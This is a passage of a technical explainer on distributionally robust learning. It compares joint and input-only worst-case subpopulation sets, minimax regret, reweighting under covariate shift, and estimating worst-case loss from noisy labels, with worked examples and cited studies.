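The extra pessimism raises some models' values more than others', so it can reverse a choice between models.

Suppose an attribute Z takes the value A for 80% of the population and B for the other 20%, and that only the distribution of Z may shift. Model 1 misclassifies 25% of cases in group A and 40% in group B. Model 2 misclassifies 30% in each group. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

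With α = 0.5, no weight can exceed 2, so the share of B can rise from 20% to at most 40%. Model 1's input-only value is then 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.31, and Model 2's is 0.30 under any mix of A and B.

The joint set also allows selection by label. Model 1's errors make up 28% of the population: 20 percentage points from A and 8 from B. The worst half of the population contains all of these errors, and correctly classified cases fill the remaining 22 points, so the joint value is 0.28/0.5 = 0.56. The same calculation for Model 2 gives 0.30/0.5 = 0.60.

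| | Average error | Joint, α = 0.5 | Input-only, α = 0.5 | Joint, α = 0.2 | Input-only, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

At α = 0.5, Model 1 does better under the joint set, but Model 2 does better under the input-only set. At α = 0.2, the two models tie under the joint set, while Model 2 is ten percentage points better under the input-only set.

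If the assumption about Z is correct, the input-only ranking is the relevant one. Model 1 errs on 25% of one group and 40% of the other, so no mix of the two groups can give it an error rate of 56%. Its error could reach 56% only if the labels within A or B differed from those in training.

For α of 0.2 or more, Model 1's input-only value is 0.25 + 0.03/α. This exceeds Model 2's value of 0.30 when α is below 0.6, so an analyst who wants to protect smaller groups will choose Model 2. With the joint set, the analyst never has a reason to choose Model 2, because Model 1 has the lower value when α is above 0.28 and the models tie at 1 otherwise.

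### With 0-1 loss, the joint set ranks models by average error

The example follows a general formula. If a classifier has average error e, its joint value under 0-1 loss is

J_α = min(1, e/α).

When e is at most α, the worst fraction α contains all the errors, so its error rate is e/α. When e is larger than α, errors can fill that fraction, so its error rate is 1. This rate depends on the model only through its average error e. For any α, selecting models by this rate is therefore the same as selecting them by average error, except that models tie once their rates reach 1.

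This is a limiting case of Theorem 1 in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018). The theorem covers joint sets that limit an f-divergence, which is the average of a convex function f of the density ratio. For any such set, the worst-case 0-1 loss rises strictly with the average error until the worst-case loss reaches 1.

This is because all errors have the same loss. In any reweighting in the set, the weights on the misclassified cases can be replaced by their average, and so can the weights on the correctly classified ones. The expected loss stays the same, and because f is convex, the divergence does not increase. The worst case therefore needs only two weights, one for errors and one for correct cases, and the values that maximize the expected loss depend only on the error rate. Duchi and Namkoong obtain the set of subpopulations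 of proportion α or more as the limiting case in which f is 0 for density ratios up to 1/α and infinite beyond that.

The theorem does not mean that joint DRO and ERM produce the same model, because classifiers are usually trained on a smooth substitute for 0-1 loss. Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers with the cross-entropy loss on eight datasets, using a joint set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Average test error was higher than with ERM on all eight, by 0.1 to 5.6 percentage points. They conclude from their theorem that joint DRO also did poorly on the worst-case 0-1 loss that it was supposed to control. They attribute the problem to the freedom to weight every pair (x, y) separately, and propose giving all cases in a predefined group the same weight.

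### Groups selected by label noise

With losses other than 0-1, the joint value no longer depends only on the average loss, but the joint set still selects cases whose labels happen to produce high losses. A regression example from Duchi and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1 in 85% of cases and uniform between −1 and 0 in the other 15%. The label is |x|, with standard normal noise added only when x is positive. The model is a line through the origin, and the loss is the absolute error.

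The line with slope 1 gives the best possible prediction at every positive input, but its predictions have the wrong sign at negative inputs. Its average loss is about 0.80 on positive inputs and 1 on negative inputs. With α = 0.15, the input-only value is about 1.16, and 60% of the worst-case weight falls on negative inputs. The joint value is about 1.90, and 75% of its weight falls on positive inputs, where no other line could do better. The joint worst-case "subpopulation" therefore consists mostly of well-predicted inputs with unlucky noise.

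Averaging over labels removes the randomness of individual labels, but label noise still matters because an input with more variable labels has a higher conditional risk even under the best possible prediction.

Duchi and colleagues relate this difference between the sets to fairness gerrymandering, a term from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017). The term originally described a classifier that looks fair on each of a few predefined groups but is very unfair to combinations of them. Suppose race and gender are independent and evenly split, and a classifier gives a positive decision only to black men and white women. Half of each gender and half of each race receive positive decisions, but no black women do.

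This is an argument for checking many more groups. But Kearns and colleagues also point out that no imperfect classifier can be fair to every possible group, because after seeing the results, someone could define a group as the people it misclassified. They compare this to overfitting and consider only groups that a limited class of rules can define from protected attributes.

The joint set has no such restriction. When a classifier's errors make up at least a fraction α of the population, the set contains the group of misclassified people, so the joint value is 1. An input-only set can't separate two people with the same inputs and different labels, so it excludes that group whenever some of the errors come from label noise. Its groups can still have very complicated borders in the input space, and in this respect it allows more groups than Kearns and colleagues do.

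Training on the highest observed losses can hurt the groups it is meant to help. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with α = 0.4 on the COMPAS dataset, which records criminal defendants' demographics and offenses and whether they re-offended. They then split the test data by each of seven yes-or-no attributes, mostly demographic, and recorded the higher of the two groups' error rates. With ERM, these rates ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. Training on the CVaR of the loss raised them by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points, though the smallest increase was within the margin of error. A more conservative joint objective, with an L² norm in its dual, raised them by 4.0 to 10.9 points.

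### What the larger set still protects

The joint set remains useful because it also covers groups with their own distribution of labels given inputs. Model 2, for example, errs on 30% of cases in both A and B. Suppose that a hidden group makes up 40% of each, and that the model errs on 60% of cases inside the group and 10% outside it. The average error is then 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30. With α = 0.4, the input-only value is also 0.30, and reweighting A and B cannot detect the group because it is equally common in both. If the group became the whole population, the error rate would be 0.60, which is above the input-only value but below the joint value of 0.30/0.4 = 0.75.

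Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a joint set to protect hidden groups of this kind. They considered a service, such as a speech recognizer, that repeatedly retrains on data from its current users. The company running it doesn't know who belongs to which group. People who get poor results are more likely to leave, so their group counts for less in the next round of ERM, its results get worse, and more of its members leave.

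Their uncertainty set is a chi-square ball around the joint distribution P:

{Q : E[(dQ/dP − 1)²] ≤ (1/α − 1)²},

where the expectation is under P and α is a lower bound on the share of the smallest group. The worst-case loss over this ball is at least as high as the loss of every group. To check this, let L be a group's density ratio. It is at most 1/α and averages 1, so E[L²] ≤ 1/α and

E[(L − 1)²] = E[L²] − 1 ≤ 1/α − 1.

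This is no larger than the radius of the ball when α is at most one half, which always holds because the smallest of two or more groups can't make up more than half of the population. By the same calculation, a radius of 1/α − 1 would be enough. For α = 0.1, that is 9 instead of 81.

This argument does not use the distribution of labels given inputs. That matters for one of their applications, a system that suggests the next word as someone types, because speakers of two dialects may continue the same words differently. A hidden group can therefore have its own distribution of labels at the same input.

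The bound's usefulness depends on how losses vary within each group. Hashimoto and colleagues expect it to be tight when all members of a group have the same loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a tail of size α with very high losses, because training then concentrates on that tail and can neglect a group with a higher average loss.

In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of equal size that a single classifier could serve well. Under repeated ERM, chance differences between the groups grew, and after about 300 rounds one group rapidly lost accuracy in most runs. With joint DRO, the minority's accuracy stayed at about 80%. This is consistent with the theorem about 0-1 loss because they trained with the logistic loss, which, unlike 0-1 loss, is larger for errors farther from the classifier's boundary.

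Their test with people used next-word models trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and the rest in Standard-American English. In 1,000 trials, online workers retyped tweets from one of the two groups with help from one of the models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. Hashimoto and colleagues then used the answers to simulate how the user population would change. Compared with ERM, joint DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight declines for the other group. The result supports the method only indirectly, because the long-term behavior was simulated and the workers' comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than completions of common words, a preference the training loss did not reflect.

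In theory, training with the joint set can produce the right compromise between hidden groups even when the groups are unknown. Duchi and Namkoong study populations in which each group has its own linear relation between inputs and label, with normally distributed inputs and noise. Under some regularity conditions, the model that minimizes the CVaR of the squared error approaches, as α goes to 0, the model with the lowest expected loss on the worst group. The result does not depend on fixed labels, because the relation between inputs and label differs between groups. In the simplest case, with no inputs, if 90% of observations scatter around 0 and 10% scatter equally widely around 10, ordinary least squares predicts 1, while the CVaR solution moves towards 5, halfway between the groups. The largest squared errors come from whichever group the prediction fits worse, so reducing them moves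 the prediction towards that group.

Label noise weakens this protection in practice. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that noisy data substantially loosen their bound and that an adversary can create high-loss examples that look just like a minority group. They also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the group it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination.

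### Averaging first or taking the tail first

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026) uses "marginal CVaR" to mean the joint value J_α. "Marginal" here means pooling the randomness of inputs and outcomes before taking the tail, so the term should not be confused with "marginal DRO".

The paper also explains why the order of the two operations matters. For the ten photographs with α = 0.2, the three possible orders give these values:

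| Order of operations | Value |
|---|---|
| Average over labels, then take the worst fraction of photographs | 9.5 |
| Take the worst fraction of labels at each photograph, then average over photographs | 8 |
| Take the worst fraction of all photograph-label pairs | 14 |

The paper uses the last order so that, in safety-critical uses, large losses are rare in the whole population, whatever their source. Taking the tail at each input first lets a mild tail at one input offset a bad one at another. Averaging over labels first, which gives the input-only value, lets good and bad outcomes offset each other among patients with the same recorded inputs.

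This can be a good reason to prefer the joint value even when the distribution of labels given inputs is certain to stay fixed. Suppose one treatment has a loss of 2 for every patient, while another has a loss of 100 for 1% of patients and 0 for the rest, and nothing in the patients' records predicts who will be harmed. The second treatment has a conditional risk of 1 at every input, so its input-only value is 1 for any α, compared with 2 for the first. With α = 0.05, the joint value is 2 for the first treatment and 20 for the second. The second treatment is better if the aim is a low expected loss in every patient population, but the input-only value is a poor guide if the aim is to avoid severe harm to individuals, because it averages the losses of harmed and unharmed patients.

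## When guarding against input shifts changes the fitted model

If one of the available models has the lowest conditional risk at every input, ERM with enough data already gives a model that is optimal under every shift in the input-only set. Robust training can improve on ERM only if no such model is available or if data are limited.

### A model that is best at every input

Write μ_θ(x) for the conditional risk of model θ at input x. Suppose that θ* satisfies μ_θ*(x) ≤ μ_θ(x) for every input x and every model θ in the class. Averaging both sides over any input distribution Q gives

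E_Q[μ_θ*(X)] ≤ E_Q[μ_θ(X)].

So θ* has the lowest expected loss under every covariate shift, and therefore the lowest worst-case loss over any input-only set.

With unlimited data, ERM minimizes E_P[μ_θ(X)], so its solution has the same average conditional risk as θ*. Its conditional risk is also never below that of θ* at any input, so the two are equal everywhere except perhaps on inputs of probability zero. Reweighting the inputs does not change this, so the ERM solution is also optimal under every distribution in the set.

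An unrestricted class normally contains such a model. It predicts the mean label at each input for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most likely label for 0-1 loss. In a restricted class, improving accuracy at one input may reduce it at another, as with the two models for groups A and B, where each model was better in a different group.

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, call the property of θ* pointwise domination and note that real models almost never have it. They also study a weaker property, calling a model a dominant strategy if it has the lowest expected loss under every reweighting in a chosen set. They prove that if a dominant strategy exists and the training distribution lies in the interior of the set, the ERM solution is also a dominant strategy. The ERM solution's expected loss minus the dominant model's is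 a linear function of the weights that is never negative on the set and is 0 at the training distribution. If this difference were positive anywhere in the set, it would be negative on the opposite side of the training distribution, so it must be 0 throughout.

A practical test for a dominant strategy is therefore to train one model with ERM and another against the uncertainty set, then compare their worst-case losses. If the losses differ, no dominant strategy exists, and correcting for a shift can help. If they are equal, a dominant strategy may still not exist, although Wen and colleagues did not encounter such a case in their experiments.

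Wen and colleagues first tried the test on 500 simulated points. When the true relation was a straight line, a linear model had almost the same worst-case loss with either kind of training. When the relation was cubic, the losses clearly differed. On real data, the test showed significant differences for linear models of liver disorders and of cars' fuel consumption, but not for seven other classification datasets or for the survival times of 1,523 cancer patients. Reweighting the training data towards a shifted test set reduced the loss on the datasets with significant differences. On the others, it made little difference and sometimes raised the loss. The significant differences disappeared when the linear models were replaced with more flexible ones based on Gaussian kernels, so Wen and colleagues suggest using a better model class as an alternative to reweighting.

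The result of the test depends on the set of weights allowed. Wen and colleagues chose weights of medium flexibility because with much more flexible weights the test would have flagged every dataset, and with much less flexible ones it would have flagged none.

If a model's conditional risk is within ε of the lowest possible value at every input, its expected loss is within ε of the lowest possible value under any covariate shift. A large error at one rare input also matters little unless α is very small, because an input with probability m can have a weight of at most m/α in any protected subpopulation.

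### A line that cannot fit both groups

In the regression example of Duchi and colleagues, the model class is too restricted to fit all the inputs. A line through the origin has to predict |x|, but the best slope is −1 for the 15% of inputs that are negative and 1 for the positive ones, whose labels are noisy.

Duchi and colleagues describe slope 1 as the ERM solution and slopes near 0 as the best for uniform performance. Calculations from their formula for the data give different answers under absolute loss:

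| Slope | Loss on negative inputs | Loss on positive inputs | Average loss | Input-only value, α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.828 | 1.16 |
| 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.816 | 1.04 |
| 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.816 | 1.04 |
| 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.825 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.861 | 1.11 |

The average loss is lowest near 0.66, so ERM already moves partway towards the minority. Someone who knew the two groups and wanted to minimize the larger of their losses would choose about 0.63, where the losses are equal. The input-only objective is lowest near 0.37 because it also protects subpopulations within each group, such as the large negative inputs, where the line's error is largest.

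Slope 0 is best by a different criterion, the distance between the prediction and the noise-free label |x|. This distance averages 0.5 in both groups at slope 0, and any other slope raises it in one group. Slope 0 is therefore the right choice for recovering the underlying relation equally well on both sides, but it is worse than ERM for keeping absolute error low in every subpopulation.

The worst-case distributions explain these differences. At slope 1, the worst case in the input-only set includes all inputs below −0.40. Among negative inputs, the worst case in the joint set includes only those below −0.75, because most of its weight is on positive inputs where the noise happens to make the loss large. Minimizing the joint value gives a slope near 0.73, which is slightly further from the minority's best slope than ERM's slope is.

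At slope 0, the worst 15% of inputs all lie above 0.82. The prediction is as far from the noise-free label at −0.9 as at 0.9, but only the label at 0.9 has noise. The noise level therefore affects the worst-case distribution of the input-only set here, although Duchi and colleagues write that it does not.

Robust training helps modestly here. Compared with ERM, the input-only solution lowers the worst-case loss from 1.04 to 1.00 and the minority's loss from 0.83 to 0.69, but raises the majority's loss from 0.81 to 0.85. A model whose slope could change at zero would do better on all three measures. It would predict |x|, with a loss of 0 on negative inputs and 0.80 on positive ones.

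### Noise that no model can remove

Label noise raises the conditional risk, so inputs with very noisy labels can make up the worst fraction under every model. Errors on other inputs then have no effect on the input-only objective.

Suppose that half of a set of X-ray films are blurred and half are sharp, and that no model can have an error rate below 40% on the blurred films. Only two models are available:

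| | Blurred films | Sharp films | Average error | Input-only, α = 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 3 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model 4 | 42% | 10% | 26% | 42% | 2 points |

With α = 0.5, the blurred films can become the whole population, so Model 3 has the lower input-only objective. It beats Model 4 by two points on blurred films but makes three times as many errors on sharp ones. Model 4 has the lower objective only when α is above 0.55.

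The problem remains in a rich class. A model with error rates of 40% and 10% would be best at every input, and ERM would choose it over the other two. But its input-only value would be 40%, the same as Model 3's, so robust training might return either model.

### Worst-case regret

The last column of the table subtracts what no available model could avoid. The regret of a model under Q is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the class achieves under Q:

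Regret_Q(θ) = E_Q[μ_θ(X)] − inf over θ′ of E_Q[μ_θ′(X)].

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose minimizing the largest regret over the uncertainty set. If one model is best at every input, it has zero regret under every covariate shift, so minimizing the largest regret rules out any model that does worse than it does on some subpopulation in the set, unlike minimizing the worst-case loss.

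Their example estimates a mean with squared error. The outcome is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second. The available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. The estimate 0.3 has losses of 0.04 and 0.29 under the two distributions, and 0.6 has losses of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO chooses 0.6 because its larger loss is smaller, but most of the loss under the second distribution comes from randomness in the outcome. The largest regret is 0.03 for the estimate 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

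With squared error, the noise cancels completely from the regret if the class contains the true mean function for each distribution. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show this in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* for data from several recorded environments. The noisiest environment can determine the largest squared error, but the largest regret depends only on how far the prediction is from each environment's mean function. They also prove that a model's largest regret over the training environments bounds its regret under any mixture of them.

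With other losses, noise still affects the fit. In the toy regression, squared-error regret for the two groups leads to slope 0, while absolute-error regret leads to a slope near −0.48. This is because noise makes the absolute error on positive inputs less sensitive to the slope, so moving from slope 1 to slope 0 raises that error by only 0.13.

Regret can also lead to a poor choice. In a counterexample by Agarwal and Zhang, three models have these losses under two distributions:

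| | First distribution | Second distribution | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects f₂ over f₃ because f₂'s regret is 0.01 lower under the first distribution, even though it is 0.5 higher under the second. This happens only because regret under the first distribution is measured against f₁'s loss of 0, which neither f₂ nor f₃ comes near. If f₁ were not in the class, f₃ would have the smallest maximum regret, so including a model that nobody would use can change which of the other two is selected.

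The greater difficulty is computing the benchmark. For the input-only set, the largest regret of θ is

sup over θ′ of CVaR_α(μ_θ(X) − μ_θ′(X)),

because the search for the worst subpopulation now includes a search for the best competing model on it. Agarwal and Zhang give an algorithm for a finite list of possible weightings. It fits the best model for each one, then repeatedly raises the weight of those with high regret and refits. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the list, which rules out listing every hidden subpopulation, and they leave covariate shift as a direction for further work. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, call subtracting each distribution's lowest loss "simple but costly". The benchmark can also be wrong. If the competing model for a small group is poor because the group has few cases, the estimated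 regret is too low, and the group appears better served than it is.

Regret can be easier to estimate than loss because it is the difference between two models' losses, so noise common to both cancels. For squared error and a convex class of models, the sampling error in Agarwal and Zhang's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n if some model has small regret everywhere. They show that the worst-case loss can't in general approach its minimum faster than 1/√n.

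DRO does not minimize regret, so its worst-case regret can be higher than the best achievable. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, studied this gap for joint sets, in which both inputs and labels may move a small distance. When the number of outputs is fixed, as in ordinary regression with one output, DRO's worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best achievable. With many inputs and outputs, it can be larger by a factor that grows with the dimension.

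### When data are limited

Słowik and Bottou show that, for a finite set of distributions, every solution of a smooth DRO problem is a stationary point of the average loss under some mixture of those distributions. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the solution also minimizes that average loss. So whether robust training changes a model depends largely on whether reweighting the data would change it.

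Reweighting reduces the effective sample size from n to roughly n/E[w²], where the weights w average 1. If only the worst fraction α of cases is used, with equal weights, this is αn.

If the model is correct, that loss brings no benefit. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that for a correct parametric model, unweighted maximum likelihood is optimal among all estimators, even when the target inputs are known to differ. It also notes that this result does not extend to every flexible class, since ordinary training is provably suboptimal under covariate shift for some kernel-based classes. A class can therefore contain the right function and still benefit from weights at realistic sample sizes.

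When the model is incorrect, importance weights reduce bias but increase variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, argue that the usual weights ignore the variance. They got better results by choosing the weights together with the model parameters when retraining the last layer of neural networks. A common compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that using a single power ignores uncertainty about how much to correct.

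Another way to reduce the variance is to ignore shifts in parts of the input that are irrelevant to the label. If a learned representation keeps all the information about the label, its density ratio is the average of the original ratio over inputs that share a representation, so it varies less. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, under further conditions, weighting by the ratio for a fixed representation of this kind gives a lower expected excess loss in large samples than weighting by the original ratio. If the representation drops something that affects the label, the weights no longer correct the whole shift.

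### Networks that fit every training label

Large neural networks can often reach nearly zero loss on every training case. Every reweighted average of the losses is then nearly zero too, and so is any estimate of the conditional risk made from them. The worst-case and ordinary objectives therefore cannot distinguish between the many models that fit the sample perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one is learned.

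*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing the weights may not change the fitted model. In a linear model trained with squared error, with more parameters than cases and linearly independent inputs, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the input vectors to the parameters, whatever the weights. From a given starting point, only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all the labels. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same model as ERM, even if the weights change during training, as they do in DRO. The paper also shows that the result holds approximately for very wide networks if the weights settle at positive values. Regularization changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

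Reweighting the loss can still matter before training ends. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but needed 183 steps to tell the rare ones apart. With larger weights on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model of such a network, both methods end at the same point, so the advantage lasts only if training stops early.

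*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that early stopping becomes essentially unnecessary in larger, deeper convolutional networks, even when some training labels are random. Stopping such a network early to help a minority may therefore raise its average error. The alternative is strong regularization. *STaR-DRO* (2026) finds that its method for known groups works best this way, because otherwise the extra weight on hard groups can lead the network to memorize their training cases.

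A third option is to keep the network's learned features and retrain only the last layer, which often has too few parameters to fit every label. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights do work there, but that the usual ones are too small. Let π be the share of the rarer of two classes and δ the number of features divided by the number of cases. For squared error and normally distributed features, the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two error rates is

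(1−π)/π + ((1−π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual weight. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, it is 4, while the full formula gives 7. If δ is 2π or more, no weight equalizes the error rates. Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they classified hair in photographs of celebrities, where the best weight was larger with fewer cases per feature. These weights depend on the class label, so the formula doesn't apply directly to hidden subpopulations of inputs.

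## Estimating expected loss when each input has one label

The worst-case subpopulation loss is the CVaR of the conditional risk μ(X), which datasets do not contain. A typical dataset has one label for each input, which gives only one loss, such as 0 or 1 where the conditional risk is 0.25.

The obvious shortcut is to use the recorded losses in place of the conditional risks. The dual formula then becomes

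inf over η of { η + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ (ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) − η)₊ },

which is the sample version of the joint value J_α. An analyst who meant to guard against input shifts is now solving the joint problem, and nothing in the calculation gives a warning. More data of the same kind does not help, because the formula converges to J_α.

Suppose a model has an error probability of 0.25 at every input, and α = 0.2. Every subpopulation, including the worst one, then has an expected error of 0.25. But a quarter of the recorded losses equal 1, so the worst fifth of the sample consists entirely of errors, and the estimate is 1 instead of 0.25.

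### Averaging repeated labels

The direct remedy is to collect several labels for each input and average their losses. With four labels each in the same example, the model gets all four wrong on 0.4% of inputs, three wrong on 4.7% and two wrong on 21.1%. The worst fifth consists of the first two groups and most of the third, and its average loss is 0.57. The estimate approaches the truth slowly as labels are added:

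| Labels per input | Estimate from many inputs (truth 0.25) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.31 |

For n inputs with m labels each, the replicate estimator is

inf over η of { η + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ ( (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢⱼ) − η )₊ },

where yᵢⱼ is the j-th label of input xᵢ. Duchi and colleagues prove that if losses lie between 0 and M, the error of this estimate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

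C (M/α) √( (1 + log(1/δ)) / min(m, n) ).

The proof adds two errors. Using n inputs instead of the whole population causes an error of order M/√n in the average of (μ(X) − η)₊. Using m labels at each input causes an error of order M/√m in each conditional risk, which the function (t − η)₊ does not increase. Dividing by α then increases both errors. With four labels per input, the bound is the same for a hundred inputs as for a million. The constant C is unspecified, so the result gives a rate but not a usable margin of error. It also applies only to a model fixed in advance, not to one chosen using the same labels.

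Because (t − η)₊ is convex, noise in the averaged losses biases the estimate upward. With many inputs and a fixed m, the estimate converges to a value between the input-only and joint values. With few inputs, optimizing over η lowers the estimate somewhat. In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) study the general problem of estimating the average of a nonlinear function of an expectation. They show that both n and m must usually grow for the error to vanish. Linear functions are an exception, which is why ERM needs only one label per input.

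A second exception is when the outer variable takes finitely many values. If the core attribute Z is one of five locations, for example, each location has many cases, and their labels serve as repeated labels for that location. The difficulty arises when Z is a photograph or a full patient record.

How quickly the bias shrinks depends on how many inputs have a conditional risk near the cutoff η. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation*, restate a result from finance about the probability that a conditional mean exceeds a threshold. If the conditional means have a smooth density, and some further conditions hold, the bias in that probability falls in proportion to 1/m. Integrating it over all thresholds above η gives the approximate bias of the worst-case loss,

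f(η) σ²(η) / (2αm),

where f is the density of μ(X) and σ²(η) is the variance of the loss at inputs whose conditional risk is η. For example, if conditional error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and α = 0.2, the true value is 0.45, and 100 labels per input give about 0.46. The earlier example converges more slowly because every input has the same conditional risk, exactly at the cutoff. There the bias falls only in proportion to 1/√m.

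These rates suggest how to divide a fixed number of labels among inputs. Rainforth and colleagues' general bound on the squared error is of order 1/n + 1/m, which favors setting n equal to m, such as 100 labels on each of 100 inputs. Under smoother conditions the bound is of order 1/n + 1/m², so n should grow like m². Ignoring constants, the same 10,000 labels would then go to about 464 inputs with about 22 labels each.

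### Where repeated labels exist

Human annotation is the main source of repeated labels, because several people can label the same photograph or sentence. Duchi and colleagues used a dataset of word pairs with 13 human similarity ratings for each pair. They trained their models on the individual ratings, ignoring which ones belonged to the same pair, and used the repeated ratings to tune and evaluate the method. A fairly small set of repeated labels can therefore be useful even when the training data has none.

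In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found very few public datasets that have many items and keep each person's response separate. Two that they used, one of tweets rated for offensiveness and one of items rated for toxicity, have five ratings per item. In their simulations, even five to ten responses per item were too few to compare two models reliably under many common metrics.

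Ordinary evaluations give little incentive to collect repeated labels. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Homan and colleagues, by contrast, found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can be the better use of a fixed budget. The choice of metric may explain the difference. An average score is linear in the ratings, so a new document adds more information than a second rating of an old one. One of Homan and colleagues' main metrics averages the responses to each item and then takes an absolute difference, which makes it nonlinear, like the worst-case subpopulation loss.

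Repeated labels also have to come from the right distribution. If the label of a chest film is a radiologist's reading, more radiologists can supply more labels, but if it is what doctors later found in the patient, further readings show how much radiologists disagree rather than how uncertain that finding is given the film. A generative model's output for a given input may also vary from run to run. Running the model again is an easy way to average out that variation, but it does not reduce the noise in a single human label.

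For many problems, it is impossible to collect a second label for the same input. A defendant either re-offends or does not, and no other defendant has exactly the same history. Duchi and colleagues compare this to estimating how a treatment's effect depends on a patient's characteristics when each patient either gets the treatment or does not. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) studies a close parallel, the CVaR of the average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics. It estimates that average with regressions, much as Li and colleagues estimate the conditional risk of a model that has already been trained.

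### Searching over weights

Duchi and colleagues avoid estimating the conditional risk at each input. For a fixed η, (μ(x) − η)₊ is the largest value of h · (μ(x) − η) over numbers h between 0 and 1. The best h is 1 if μ(x) exceeds η and 0 if it is lower. Choosing such a number for every input gives a weight function h, and

E[(μ(X) − η)₊] = sup over h with values in [0, 1] of E[h(X)(μ(X) − η)].

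Since h depends only on the input, it stays constant while we average over the labels at that input. This means that E[h(X)μ(X)] = E[h(X)ℓ], where ℓ is again short for ℓ(θ; X, Y). Substituting the loss into the dual formula gives the variational form:

I_α = inf over η of { η + (1/α) sup over h of E[h(X)(ℓ − η)] }.

The formula now contains an average instead of the conditional risk, and we can estimate that average for any given h from a sample with one label per input. If h selects a region with many cases, the label noise there largely averages out because neighboring inputs take the place of repeated labels.

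This works only if h cannot select cases one at a time. If all the inputs in the sample differ, an unrestricted h can be 1 wherever the recorded loss exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. The supremum is then the average of (ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) − η)₊, which gives the joint value again. The weights, rather than the model, have overfit to the recorded labels. In the example above, the "worst" group that h selects would do no worse than average on fresh labels for the same inputs. With m labels per input, h has to give all m the same weight, and the unrestricted search reproduces the replicate estimator.

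The remedy is to restrict h to a smaller class of functions ℋ. Suppose 1,000 inputs lie along a line, each with one label and an error probability of 0.25. They are divided into ten blocks of 100 neighbors, and h must be constant within each block. With α = 0.2, the estimate is the average error in the two worst blocks, typically about 0.30 instead of 1. But this restriction can also average out real differences between inputs in the same block. If half the inputs in every block have an error probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.1, the true worst-case value is 0.4, but the estimate is still about 0.30.

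In the population, restricting h can only lower the result. For each η, the supremum over ℋ is at most the supremum over all functions with values in [0, 1], so

inf over η of { η + (1/α) sup over h in ℋ of E[h(X)(ℓ − η)] } ≤ I_α.

The restricted value is a lower bound, so some protected subpopulation may have a loss above it, which is a problem for a method meant to guarantee performance. But it is still an upper bound on the loss of every subpopulation whose density ratio, multiplied by α, belongs to ℋ. If ℋ contains h = α · dQ₀/dP_X, this h has mean α, so the two η terms cancel and the expression equals the expected loss under Q₀. In a finite sample, h can still fit some noise, so the estimate may be above or below the true value.

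### Three ways to restrict the weights

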